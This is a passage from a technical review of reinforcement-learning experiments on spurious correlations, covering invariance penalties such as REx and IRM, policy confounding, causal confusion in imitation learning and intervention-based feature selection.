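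REx outperformed both IRM and pooled training on the two tasks, though the results appear only as learning curves. Krueger and colleagues suggest that REx did better because it also protects against changes in the distribution of inputs, which happen naturally as a policy changes. The amount of unpredictable noise also varies in these tasks, which should favour IRM. Krueger and colleagues did not vary the two factors separately, so their explanation is a conjecture.

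The linear calculation does not explain the result either, since it favoured pooled training over equal risks at η = 3. The real tasks have many state variables, nonlinear rewards and a policy that changes during training, any of which could matter. The experiment measured returns but not how strongly each agent's actions depended on the copies, so the REx agents may have ignored the copies or used them in a way that happened to work at η = 3.

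A comparison with an agent that never received the copies would have helped to settle this. Krueger and colleagues included a similar comparison in their experiment with coloured digits, where the link between colour and label reverses at test time. A model that saw only grey digits reached 73.0% accuracy, compared with 68.7% for REx, 66.9% for IRM and 17.1% for pooled training. REx therefore recovered most of the accuracy that pooled training lost by relying on colour.

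### Noise levels and a noise-free control

The linear calculation predicts that reliance on the copies grows with the noise. Testing this requires training agents at several noise levels, including zero. Krueger and colleagues report no such comparison, and they do not give the size of ε in their description of the experiment.

Poor returns at η = 3 could then come from the noise, the larger scale of the copies in training, or the network's response to tripled values it was not trained on.

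*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* contains a similar experiment with a noise-free control. Although the paper's theory assumes that each observation identifies the state, its reinforcement learning experiment adds normally distributed noise with variance 0.01. The task is cart-pole swing-up, and the agent also receives a clean copy of the last number in the state, multiplied by 1 or 2 in training and by 3 at test. The invariance method learns one representation shared by all environments and another for what is specific to each. A classifier is trained to predict the environment from the shared representation, and the representation is trained to make this impossible. Over ten runs, the method had a much smaller gap between training and test returns than pooled SAC or a version with an IRM penalty on the critic.

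Pooled SAC still failed in the new environment when the experimenters removed the noise, so noise is not necessary for this kind of failure. In the linear example, by contrast, fully trained pooled predictors ignored the display when σ² was 0.

The difference may arise because the observation also included an environment identifier, which lets the agent convert the copy exactly. Without noise, the converted copy is then as good as the state in training, so the training loss does not favour the state. With any noise, the converted copy is better. The agent in the linear example has no identifier, so relying on even an exact copy increases the training loss there. The identifier also creates a problem at test, because its value must either be new to the agent or belong to the wrong environment.

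The noise was also small, with a variance of 0.01. Averaging a hundred readings leaves the same variance in the linear example, where the pooled predictor did only slightly worse than the sensor alone at η = 3. That difference is too small to account for a serious failure. The experiment therefore supports the claim that agents fail when the scale of a copied feature changes, but it provides little evidence about how much sensor noise contributes.

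The two experiments are not fully independent, since Amy Zhang is an author of both papers and the SAC settings they list are identical. (Sonar and colleagues later described Krueger's copies as noisy, but the original appendix makes clear that the copying happens before the noise enters.)

Khraishi and Okhrati (2023), in *Simple Noisy Environment Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning*, varied noise systematically but did not plant a spurious feature. They trained three algorithms on five simulated robot tasks, altering between 1% and 100% of steps or episodes, and tested the policies without noise. In all 15 combinations of algorithm and task, the best noise setting beat training without noise, by between 0.8% and 90%. The best setting altered the observations in eight combinations, and altered the rewards or ended episodes early in the other seven. They picked the best setting from many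 after seeing the results, with only five or ten runs per setting, so part of the gain is probably luck. If noise can improve training by itself, a sweep with a planted copy also needs agents without the copy at every noise level, because a change in returns could otherwise come from the noise alone.

### Distractors that track the state exactly

A feature can mislead an agent even when the agent also sees the full state. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, first noticed this in the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, where reward depends on how far right the character moves. Maps of which pixels influenced the policy highlighted the timer and the scoreboard. The game is deterministic, so the timer correlates with progress through a level. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the target training reward of 5,000.

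Covering the scoreboard during training raised one network's average reward on 11 new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 and another's from 1,130 to 1,250, with a standard deviation between runs of 40. The scoreboard therefore did some harm, but most of the gap between training and test rewards remained.

Song and colleagues then built a simpler version of the problem. The underlying task is linear control, in which each new state is a linear function of the old state and the action, and the cost is quadratic in both. The agent observes

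o = (W_c s, W_θ s)

where W_c is the same in every domain and W_θ changes. Both parts contain the complete state without error. The second part has many more numbers than the first, 1,000 against 100 in the default version. Song and colleagues call its size the "noise dimension", but it contains no random noise.

With one training domain, a policy can take any share of its information from the stable part and the rest from the changing part without behaving differently. Song and colleagues prove, for a one-step version of the problem, that gradient descent from a random start does not remove the dependence on the changing part. In their simulations, the gap between training and test costs grew roughly with the square root of the number of distractors. Adding linear layers reduced this gap. The extra layers did not expand the set of policies the network could represent, but they changed which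 of the equally good policies gradient descent reached.

They also tested memorisation by hiding the stable part completely. One small image network could still learn 30 versions of a linear control task, but not 50. A network with more layers could learn two but not five, and a still larger one could not learn two, so more capacity did not mean more memorisation. On CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels, nearly all the image networks they tried earned the maximum reward of 10 on 100 training levels, but their rewards on new levels ranged from 2.5 to 6.5.

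### Invariant policy optimisation

Sonar and colleagues tested invariant policy optimisation (IPO), the game between domain-specific policies, on the same linear control problem, with a state of 20 numbers. This table gives the average cost in a new domain (lower is better).

| Method | 1,000 distractors, 2 domains | 1,000 distractors, 5 domains | 1,000 distractors, 10 domains | 100 distractors, 5 domains | 2,000 distractors, 5 domains |
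|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on pooled costs | 97.7 | 78.6 | 68.8 | 46.3 | 94.7 |
| The same with two linear layers | 86.2 | 64.5 | 51.4 | 36.3 | 79.1 |
| IPO with a fixed representation | 78.8 | 52.3 | 43.2 | 42.5 | 59.4 |
| Oracle that sees only the state | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 |

With five domains and 1,000 distractors, IPO closed more than half the gap between pooled training and the oracle. The differences are large compared with the variation between the ten runs. With 100 distractors, the two-layer policy did better than IPO.

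No method reached the oracle because five training domains are too few to rule out every policy that uses distractors. The policy has 1,020 weights for each of the 20 numbers in the action, and each domain imposes 20 conditions on those weights. Five domains impose only 100 conditions, which leaves many policies that use distractors and are optimal in all five. Ruling out all of these policies would take 51 domains. With 100 distractors it would take only six, which fits the much lower costs in that column.

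A policy that is optimal in all five domains satisfies the invariance condition even if it uses distractors, so the condition cannot be the reason IPO produced better policies than pooled training. A more likely reason is that the alternating updates, like the additional linear layer, led to a solution with less weight on the distractors.

In a second test, a robot in a grid had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The keys were red in one training domain, green in the other, and grey at test. In the test, IPO earned an average reward of 0.85, compared with 0.80 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. IPO was more consistent over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.03 compared with 0.12 for PPO. The difference in average reward is about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be chance.

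The colour of the key carries no information about where to go, so using it doesn't help a policy in training. The simulator represents red as 0, green as 1 and grey as 5, so the failures may just be a reaction to an unusually large input. This test is therefore more like the television in the background than the wall display.

The third test involved opening doors, with hinge friction of 0 or 0.1 in training and between 1.1 and 1.5 at test. This changes the physics but not the observations. IPO succeeded slightly more often than PPO at every level of friction (81.0% against 78.2% at the highest), but there were only five runs and their results varied widely. The robots' behaviour is more informative. IPO learned to pull the handle with the inside of the hook in all five runs. PPO did so in one run, used the outside of the hook in three and mixed the two in another. Pushing with the outside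 of the hook works when the door moves easily but is less reliable when it doesn't, so it is a shortcut in the choice of action and involves no spurious feature.

### Separating variables, backgrounds and camera angles

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* also includes three tests without sensor noise. In the simplest, the observation has three variables, and the third is an effect of the second. The three training environments differ in their random disturbances. The method correctly selected the first two variables, and a predictor that used only those had no generalisation error when the experimenters set the third to new values. A predictor that puts any weight on the third can have an arbitrarily large error.

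The other two tests used images of a simulated running cheetah. When the background colour changed, a model of the dynamics had lower error with the invariance method than with pooled training. IRM started with a much higher error, improved slowly and was hard to tune. When the camera angle changed, a policy that imitated an expert made more mistakes under every method, but mistakes increased more slowly with the invariance method. Both tests used only two training environments, and neither gave the agent a feature that was more accurate than the state.

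Newer experiments have used other kinds of planted features. The benchmark in *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) includes three:

- Autonomous distractors fluctuate independently of the state and the agent's actions.
- Mimicking distractors are also independent, but copy the scale, variance and rhythm of real sensor channels.
- Reward-correlated distractors follow the typical rise of reward within an episode, although they depend only on the time elapsed.

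Distractors of the last kind, like the timer in Sonic, correlate with the agent's actions because both change over an episode. None of the three kinds measures the state more exactly, so a better position sensor would not remove the reason for using them.

In the cart-pole test by da Costa Cunha and colleagues, the planted features reveal the best action during training, but the causal policy receives only the correct features by design. Its success shows that removing a known shortcut helps, but not whether an invariance method could have identified the shortcut.

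### Risk extrapolation for models of the environment

Data from different people or programs can also serve as different domains. *Domain Generalization for Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Clark, Chung and colleagues, 2022) stud 

ied *offline* reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recordings and cannot try actions. Its method trains a model to predict the next state and reward, then trains a policy inside that model. The policy can exploit the model's mistakes, especially in states that the recordings rarely cover.

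One study treated each demonstrator as a domain and used REx to equalise the model's prediction errors across five demonstrators. Its nine datasets covered three simulated robots and three levels of demonstrator skill. On every dataset, REx improved the likelihood that the model assigned to data from new demonstrators, on average and for the worst demonstrator. The results for mean squared error were mixed.

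Clark and colleagues found no correlation between a model's likelihood on new data and the return of a policy trained with it. In six of the nine datasets, the highest-scoring policy came from a model trained with REx. But three of the four penalty weights they tried were nonzero, so REx models would be expected to produce the best policy in about seven datasets even if the penalty made no difference. The strongest penalty produced the best policy in five, more than the two or so expected by chance, but each average came from only three runs and returns sometimes varied widely. On one dataset, the best policy had an average return of 6,687 with a standard deviation of 4,888.

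The training data contained no planted copy or sensor noise. The experiment is evidence that equalising errors helps a model predict unfamiliar behaviour, which is a different benefit from avoiding a feature whose meaning changes.

### Comparisons with pooled training

On image classification, the advantage of invariance methods largely disappears when experimenters train and tune pooled training as carefully. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a collection of datasets and algorithms with common rules for training and choosing settings. No method improved on the average accuracy of pooled training by more than one percentage point under any of the model-selection rules tested.

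Krueger and colleagues found the same for REx on four of the datasets. These are accuracies in per cent from 2020:

| Method | Coloured digits | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 52.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 78.1 | 84.4 | 66.6 |
| REx (variance penalty) | 52.1 | 77.9 | 85.8 | 66.7 |

VLCS combines photographs from several collections, while PACS and OfficeHome mix photographs with drawings and other styles. The coloured-digits column is the most revealing, because REx had beaten pooled training by more than 50 points on a version of this task. That earlier comparison used settings from work that had tuned them on the test domain. DomainBed does not allow this, so Krueger and colleagues chose settings with validation examples from the training domains. On those examples, a model that relies on colour does better than one that ignores it, so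 the selection favours the shortcut. REx can remove the shortcut, but a designer has no simple way to tell from the training data when it has.

Later work improved the results of pooled training further. *Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks* (2021) used a stronger network and better data augmentation, and beat the best competing method on every dataset it compared. Adding specialised methods to this baseline did not improve it, and some made it worse. *ERM++* (2023) also outperformed recent specialised methods on DomainBed by tuning pooled training more carefully.

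Pooled training can still learn planted shortcuts. In another experiment in *Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks*, every class appeared in training as paintings, except giraffes, which appeared as sketches. At test, the network labelled sketches from all classes as giraffes. In most DomainBed datasets, a picture's style is only weakly related to its class, so an invariance method has less to correct. Nastl and Hardt's comparison fits this pattern, because models using all features outperformed those using only causal features on natural data where the relationships shifted only moderately. Whether a method like REx is worth using therefore depends on how strong the spurious correlation is and how much it changes, and both are extreme for the wall display.

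More recent studies of IRM report similar limits. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) found that IRMv1, the usual approximation of IRM, does not reliably produce invariant predictors and can overfit to spurious features when there are few training domains. The paper proposes extrapolating the penalty to artificial mixtures of the domains. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which tests IRM on text classification, deliberately varies the strength of each shortcut between training environments because IRM cannot detect a correlation that stays constant. Researchers who collect data from real sites cannot control this variation.

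### Timing of the penalty

The results of REx and IRM depend heavily on when the penalty begins. On coloured digits, Krueger and colleagues got the best results by training with little penalty for about 100 passes through the data and then increasing it sharply. An early penalty pushes the network towards the same prediction for every input, which is an easy way to equalise risks. A late penalty has little effect, because a network that has memorised its training examples has almost no error on them in any domain, so the risks are already nearly equal. Pooled training alone eventually brought both penalties close to zero for the same reason.

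They suggest increasing the penalty when accuracy on the training examples starts to exceed accuracy on held-out examples from the same domains. This rule uses no test data, but they derived it from the same runs that support it. Clark and colleagues used a related rule. They trained each model on pooled data until its validation error stopped improving, then trained it with the penalty for the same number of passes.

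Even with good timing, few settings may work. Krueger and colleagues tried 340 random combinations of settings on three harder versions of the digits task, in which the mix of classes, digits or shades also differed between domains. When these differences were strong, REx beat random guessing in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of the combinations, while IRM never did. This supports their claim that REx handles changes in the distribution of inputs better than IRM, but most REx runs failed too.

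### When some domains are noisier

REx can also select the wrong feature when the target is less predictable in some domains than in others. Krueger and colleagues explain this with the chain of cause X₁, target Y and effect X₂ that Arjovsky and colleagues used. If a predictor puts weight a on X₁ and b on X₂, its risk is

(a + b − 1)²σ₁² + (b − 1)²σ_Y² + b²σ₂²

where σ₁² is the variance of X₁, and σ_Y² and σ₂² are the variances of the disturbances in Y and X₂. If only σ₂² differs between domains, the risks are equal only when b = 0. The lowest risk then comes from a = 1, which is the causal predictor. If only σ_Y² differs, equal risks require b = 1, and the best remaining choice is a = 0. REx then relies entirely on the effect and ignores the cause.

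The simulations match this calculation. When the noise in the effects varied, both IRM and REx recovered the right weights almost exactly. When the noise in the target varied instead, the mean squared error in the weights on the effects reached 19.2 for REx in one version, compared with 0.10 for IRM. Subtracting the variance of the target from each domain's risk did not solve the problem, and it made REx worse in cases where it had worked before.

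For a controller, noise in the target could differ between sites because one site has stronger gusts of wind, or because the policy spends more time in states where rewards are hard to predict. An experiment on the cart could test the effect of this difference by adding noise to the reward at only one training site and comparing how far REx and IRM shift weight from the sensor to the display.

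## Experiments on data collection: how an agent's behaviour creates or breaks the correlation

In the experiments with planted features, the experimenters chose the training domains and therefore the correlations the agent would encounter. But an agent that learns by acting also produces its own training data. If it always does things in the same order, unrelated features become correlated in that data, and changing its behaviour can break the correlation.

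### A noisy cause and a clean correlate

Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, give a small example in which noise and behaviour act together. An agent starts in state A and has two actions. The second action takes it straight to state C. The first takes it into a corridor of n cells, and it reaches state B only if it keeps choosing the first action in every cell. A single second action sends it back to A. Leaving B or C earns a reward of 1. The reward predictor does not see the states, only two features that are zero everywhere except in B and C:

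- f₁, the causal feature, is 1 in both states, but fails and reads 0 with probability p.
- f₂, the clean feature, is always 1 in C and always 0 in B.

If a fraction q of episodes ends in B, the best linear predictor gives f₁ a weight of q/(p + q − pq). An agent that acts at random reaches B rather than C with probability 1/(1 + 2ⁿ), which makes the weight

1 / (1 + 2ⁿp)

The sensor's weight in the linear example, 1/(1 + 10σ²), has the same form. In the corridor, each extra cell doubles the effect of the noise. If f₁ fails 1% of the time (p = 0.01), its weight is 0.93 with three cells, 0.44 with seven and 0.09 with ten. A random policy therefore favours the causal feature only when n is well below log₂(1/p), which is about 6.6 here. Without noise, the weight is 1 at any corridor length, as long as the agent reaches B at least once.

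More random episodes would not help, because the proportion that ends in B would stay the same. If the agent instead goes to B in half of its episodes, the weight on f₁ rises to 0.99.

Volodin and colleagues use this to define the correct causal graph of an environment as the one that does best under the least favourable policy:

G* = the graph G that minimises the maximum of L_π(G) over all policies π

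Here L_π(G) is the prediction error of the graph on data from policy π. Relying on f₁ gives an error of at most p. Relying on f₂ gives an error of 1 if the agent always goes to B, so this minimax definition favours f₁ however long the corridor is. It does not rule out f₂ completely, because when f₁ has a weight of 1, f₂ can have any weight up to 2p without changing the worst-case error.

In another of their examples, two hidden states look the same but lead to different outcomes, and the agent's first action determines which state it enters. The best prediction from the current observation then depends on how often the policy takes each action. Under the definition, the minimax graph gives both outcomes a probability of one half, which is accurate only for a policy that takes the two actions equally often.

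Volodin and colleagues prove that data from a random policy is enough if some graph predicts everything perfectly, the data is unlimited, and the learner always finds the best fit.

### Rewards for finding errors in the model

To find informative policies, they train the agent on an *intervention reward*, which replaces the normal reward for a while:

1. Collect data with a random policy and fit a linear model that predicts each feature from all the features one step earlier. A penalty on the weights keeps the graph sparse.
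2. Use the graph to design a reward for behaviour that could contradict it.
3. Train the agent on that reward with PPO.
4. Add the agent's new data to the old data, refit the model and repeat.

They compare three rewards. The *edge* reward tests a single arrow in the graph. If there is an arrow from feature i to feature j, meaning that i raises j, the agent gets more reward when i is high and j is low. The agent gets the *node* reward for setting one feature to a chosen value while keeping other things similar, and the *loss* reward for reaching situations that the model predicts badly.

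The test environment was a grid-world in which food restores the agent's health and keys open chests. Food sometimes appears in cells that contain none, so the agent's observations of the true cause are noisy. In one map the agent has to pick up the key before the food, and in another the key and food are close together. The agent therefore usually holds a key when it eats, and the model learns that keys improve health. To discover the error, the agent has to use up its key on a chest and then eat without one.

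When the items were in random places on a small map, a random policy and a policy trained on the normal reward both led to the correct graph. On the other two maps they almost never did, and policies trained on the intervention rewards did so more often. The loss reward worked best on the fixed map because it doesn't require choosing the right edge or feature to test. As the number of features grew, training on the edge and node rewards stopped producing good policies.

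These results concern the graph, and Volodin and colleagues did not measure whether an agent that used the better graph would get more reward. They also designed the features by hand. They varied the behaviour but report no comparison across noise levels, so it is hard to tell how much the noise mattered, and in an appendix they mention learning the graph from evaluation data "without noise".

### Policy confounding

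An agent can also create a misleading correlation when its observations contain no errors at all. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this *policy confounding*. Their main example is a maze with two goals at the far end:

1. At the start, the agent sees a green or a purple signal. Reaching the goal of the same colour earns 1, reaching the other costs 1, and every step costs 0.1. The signal then disappears, but the agent's input includes its past observations.
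2. Early in training, the agent wanders. Its location reveals nothing about the signal, so it has to use the remembered signal to choose a goal.
3. Later, it settles on one route for each colour, for example along the top after green and along the bottom after purple. Its location now reveals what the signal was.
4. The remembered signal has become redundant after the first move, and the network gradually stops using it.
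5. In the test, ice in the middle of the maze makes the agent slip from one route to the other. It can then no longer choose the correct goal.

Formally, a representation is confounded if the expected reward in a represented state differs between observing the agent there and placing it there. Under the trained policy, an agent at the green goal always earns 1. If somebody places the agent there, it earns 1 or loses 1, depending on the signal. A representation that keeps only the location is therefore confounded.

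To check that the network ignored the signal, Suau and colleagues swapped only the signal's colour in the agent's input and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the swap had a strong effect in the top right cell, where the agent has to choose a goal. By 100,000 steps, the effect had disappeared.

Policy confounding differs from the preference for a clean display over a noisy sensor, because location is no more accurate than the remembered signal. Policy confounding also explains why the timer in Sonic reliably indicates the character's position only while the policy stays the same.

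Suau and colleagues call the ice an *out-of-trajectory* test. It forces the agent onto paths that were possible in the original maze but that its policy had stopped taking. They built two more such tests. In Key2Door, the agent always starts near a key during training, so it learns that being close to the door means having the key. In the test, it starts close to the door without the key. In Diversion, the agent observes its row and column but always walks along the top row during training. In the test, an obstacle forces it onto the bottom row.

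In all three environments, PPO's test return first rose with training and then fell as the agent committed to one path. PPO learns only from data its current policy has just produced. Deep Q-networks (DQN), which learn from a store of older experience, remained optimal in the original and altered environments. This protection depends on the size of the store. In the maze, DQN's test return declined when the store held the last 10,000 steps instead of 100,000, because recent policies had all taken the same routes.

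Random actions can restore generalisation without a large replay buffer. DQN with the small buffer generalised again when it kept choosing 10% of its actions at random, and PPO's test return in the maze stopped falling when random actions replaced 20% of its choices. The added randomness was not enough in Key2Door, because an agent that starts beside the key will usually have picked it up before it reaches the door, even if it takes some random actions on the way. Suau and colleagues designed these small environments to expose the problem, and they leave open how common it is in realistic tasks.

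### The advantage function

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) argues that using the *advantage*, a standard part of many algorithms, reduces policy confounding. Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely in proportion to a score. This score can be the action's expected return, Q, or its advantage, which is Q minus the average value of the situation. Both scores give the same exact gradient, but the choice matters when the algorithm estimates the gradient from a limited batch.

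Suppose the network keeps only the agent's location and ignores whether it has the key. Suau proves that the advantage of a state-action pair is then

(1 − P) × (Q − average Q of the other pairs)

where P is the pair's share of all visits to that location, and the average covers the other state-action pairs at the same location, weighted by how often they occur. Common pairs get small scores and rare ones get large scores. The numbers for the cell beside the door in Key2Door show the effect:

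| Probability of the best action | Visits on which the agent has the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

In every row, Q is 1 with the key and 0 without it. An algorithm that uses Q directly therefore keeps reinforcing the move to the right when the agent has the key, and samples without the key don't discourage that move.

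In the same three environments, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and the altered versions, while agents trained on Q failed in the altered ones. In the earlier experiments, PPO had failed even though it used advantages. Suau attributes this to most versions of PPO normalising the advantages in each batch, which removes the scaling. Switching normalisation on did make agents fail the tests again. Larger batches helped agents trained on Q in Key2Door and Diversion, but had little effect in the maze.

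The reweighting may not be the whole reason. In the maze, agents trained on advantages also kept using several routes, so their location never became a reliable substitute for the signal. The theorem assumes that the algorithm estimates Q at least partly from actual returns, because otherwise a network that ignores the key would get Q wrong too. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex tasks.

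### When is an agent's own data misleading?

*Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration* (Lyle, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows that agents which learn online, from their own actions, can mistake correlates for causes if they explore too little. The problem affects many algorithms, including some that are mathematically guaranteed to act almost optimally after a limited number of mistakes. Such a guarantee concerns reward in the training environment, where relying on a shortcut may not reduce reward. Lyle and colleagues propose an exploration strategy in which the agent collects data by testing causal hypotheses through interaction with the environment. This strategy avoided causal confusion better than existing methods and improved generalisation in a range of tasks.

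Schulte and Poupart (2025) prove in *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* that ordinary conditional probabilities are already causal if the learner observes everything that the data-collecting policy used to choose its actions. This condition holds for agents that learn from their own exploration. Confounding becomes possible when the data come from a policy with more information than the learner, such as a human demonstrator who sees more than the robot.

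The two results concern different questions. In the maze, the probability of reward given both the location and the remembered signal is correct. The failure occurs because the network drops the signal and the data no longer penalise it for doing so. In the corridor example, Schulte and Poupart's condition does not hold, because the policy receives the states while the reward predictor receives only f₁ and f₂.

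In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from recorded data. *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Gupta, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) studies whether the agent can choose its training examples from the recordings more selectively. This can make it train more often on rare counterexamples to a spurious correlation, but it can't supply any that the recordings lack.

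### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes the best-known case of a misleading correlation in recorded behaviour. A network learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. Its camera shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded actions very well, but when the network drives, the light comes on only after the network itself has braked. A network of the same design drives better with the dashboard covered, although it has less information.

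De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in two control tasks and three Atari games by showing the imitator the expert's previous action. In Pong, this lowered both the error on held-out recordings and the score in play. They cite the same pattern in a driving simulator. A policy with access to the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one without, but covered 145 units of distance instead of 269 and had about twice as many collisions.

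Their remedy has two stages. The first trains a single network to imitate the expert with any subset of the inputs. In each training example a random mask hides some inputs, and the network also receives the mask. The second stage looks for the right mask by intervention, in one of two ways:

- *Expert queries.* The imitator collects situations in which the masked policies disagree most and asks the expert what to do. Masks whose policies agree with the expert become more likely.
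- *Policy execution.* The imitator tries policies with different masks in the environment, records the total reward of each run and estimates how much each input helps or harms.

With n inputs there are 2ⁿ masks, so the method assumes that each input contributes separately to the result and fits a linear regression. For the games, another network first compresses each image to 30 numbers. These are the scores with policy execution:

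| Imitator | Pong | Enduro | UpNDown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 15.0 | 39.5 | 80.9 |
| Previous action visible | −4.0 | 30.5 | 24.8 |
| Original images, compressed | 12.3 | 36.7 | 54.5 |
| Previous action visible, compressed | −4.0 | 28.2 | 24.0 |
| The same, after interventions | 11.6 | 32.4 | 66.3 |

In the two control tasks, policy execution found the true causes within tens of episodes. Expert queries also worked there, with far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly asks the expert about situations the imitator gets into. Expert queries did not work in the Atari games, and de Haan and colleagues suspect this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to reward.

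They added the previous action to the input themselves in all these tests, and they describe the settings as simpler than the natural ones. Later methods need less interaction but cover narrower cases. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with imitators that repeat the previous action. Because the source of the problem is known in advance, its method can learn from recordings alone. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues vary only the starting state. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the expert, and they apply it to cart-pole and a simple robot arm.

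According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), the only fix shown to transfer from one such case to another is querying the expert online, which is resource-intensive. The paper calls these failures a "standing hazard" of imitation learning. It also notes that their cause is disputed, since some earlier work attributes them to feedback between an imitator's actions and its later observations rather than to causal confusion.

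### Random actions as a test of control

Interventional Boundary Discovery (IBD), the method in *Discovering What You Can Control*, applies random actions before training to find out which inputs the agent can influence. The paper's motivating example has a hidden cause that drives both the agent's actions and a distractor. The distractor can then share more information with the actions than a real state variable does, even though no action affects it. Random actions have no connection to the hidden cause, so they break this link. The test works as follows:

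1. Record 80 runs of 200 steps with a simple probe policy, which needs no training.
2. Record another 80 runs in which every action is random.
3. For each input, measure its average change over 1, 5 and 10 steps in every run.
4. Test whether these changes differ between the two sets of runs, with a correction for the large number of tests.
5. Keep the inputs that differ and hide the others from the agent during training.

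The benchmark uses the autonomous, mimicking and reward-correlated distractors from the previous section. The easy version adds 6 autonomous ones, while the medium and hard versions add 50 and 100 of mixed types, more than half of them mimics. An agent trained with SAC then earned these average returns over five runs:

| Task and number of distractors | All inputs | Inputs most correlated with actions | Inputs chosen by IBD | True state only |
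|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, 50 | 12 | 12 | 929 | 925 |
| Running cheetah, 50 | 113 | 38 | 479 | 472 |
| Cart-pole, 50 | 725 | 78 | 834 | 821 |
| Spinning finger, 50 | 365 | 1 | 587 | 775 |
| Walker, 50 | 902 | 129 | 792 | 785 |
| Walker, 100 | 414 | 87 | 842 | 785 |

(The third column uses mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence that also captures nonlinear relationships.)

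IBD matched an agent given only the true state in 11 of 12 settings. Selecting inputs by correlation often did worse than using all of them, even though that method was given the number of inputs to keep. With 50 distractors, the walker did better with all its inputs than with a filtered set, so filtering mainly helps when distractors heavily outnumber useful inputs.

A further experiment added a real hidden cause and measured accuracy by F1, which is 1 when a method keeps all the right inputs and no wrong ones. When the hidden cause affected both the actions and 12 distractors, the F1 of selection by mutual information fell from 0.92 to 0.40, while IBD's F1 stayed at about 0.95.

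The standard test can miss inputs whose average level responds to actions but whose step-by-step changes do not. When the experimenters added six such inputs, the test found almost none of them, while a second test on average levels found all six. A more basic limitation is that an input can be relevant even if the agent cannot control it. If a gauge beside the track measured gusts of wind that push the cart, the agent could not influence its reading, and IBD would discard it. This cannot happen in the benchmark, because every input outside the agent's control is irrelevant by design.

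### Correlations that no action can break

All these methods rely on actions that can break the correlation between the misleading feature and the thing it stands for. The agent can spend its key before it eats or take another route through the maze, and an imitator can drive the car itself. No action can do this for the wall display, which shows η times the position wherever the agent moves the cart.

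At a single site, therefore, the methods in this section would keep the display or even favour it. A predictor that uses only the display has zero error under every policy, so the minimax definition of Volodin and colleagues selects it over the noisy sensor. Policy execution would also select the display, because it leads to higher returns at the training site. IBD would retain it because the agent's pushes move the cart and so change the display. Reweighting with the advantage function cannot help, since the data contain no rare cases with a different unit. Expert queries would at best show that an expert who watches the cart ignores a false display, but the same expert would also ignore a false sensor reading.

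Behaviour has some influence when there are two training sites with different units. If the agent lets the cart range more widely, the sensor's error becomes small relative to the distances. With η = 1 and 2, a noise variance of 1 and a position variance of V, the sensor's weight after pooled training is

0.1V / (0.1V + 1)

This rises from 0.09 for V = 1 to 0.91 for V = 100, which requires the cart to range ten times as far. If the cart then returns to its usual range at a new site with η = 5, the risk is 0.86 instead of 3.31. But at η = 3 it is 0.83 instead of 0.54, because the predictor now relies more on a sensor that is poor at short distances. Exploration changed the balance between the two errors here, but the variation in η came from the sites.

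Exploration can also help an agent with memory work out a new unit. The further the cart is from the centre, the less the sensor's error matters when the agent compares the two instruments. One pair of readings ten metres out is as informative about η as a hundred pairs one metre out. The agent then knows how to convert this display, but it has learned nothing about the unit at the next site.

The correlation itself breaks only if η varies during training, which means either adding sites, as invariance methods require, or changing the display's unit between episodes. The agent could vary η only if one of its actions affected the display, such as pressing a button that switches from metres to feet. An intervention reward for prediction errors would then give it a reason to press the button.

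## Experiments with learned causal models and separated representations

An agent that trains at one site never sees the display in another unit, and it cannot change the unit by acting. Some methods try to make up for this missing variation without adding sites. Some of them learn a causal model of the environment and use it to generate new combinations of features or to filter the agent's inputs. Others train a network to represent correlated features separately. In most of the experiments the agent received exact observations, and sensor noise weakens each method differently.

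### Hidden variables that link parts of the state

Ding and colleagues formalise their example of daylight and traffic as a *state-confounded MDP*. At each step a hidden variable cₜ takes a random value from a fixed distribution, and every number in the next state depends on it:

sⁱₜ₊₁ ~ Pⁱ(· | sₜ, aₜ, cₜ)

Here sⁱ is the i-th number in the state. Because the same cₜ enters several of these equations, numbers such as brightness and traffic density become correlated. The reward does not depend directly on cₜ.

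The robust version maximizes the policy's return under the worst distribution of cₜ within a set distance of the training distribution. Older robust methods guard against any small change in the transition probabilities. Allowing only small changes leaves out heavy traffic at night, while allowing large ones also includes impossible situations and makes the agent too cautious.

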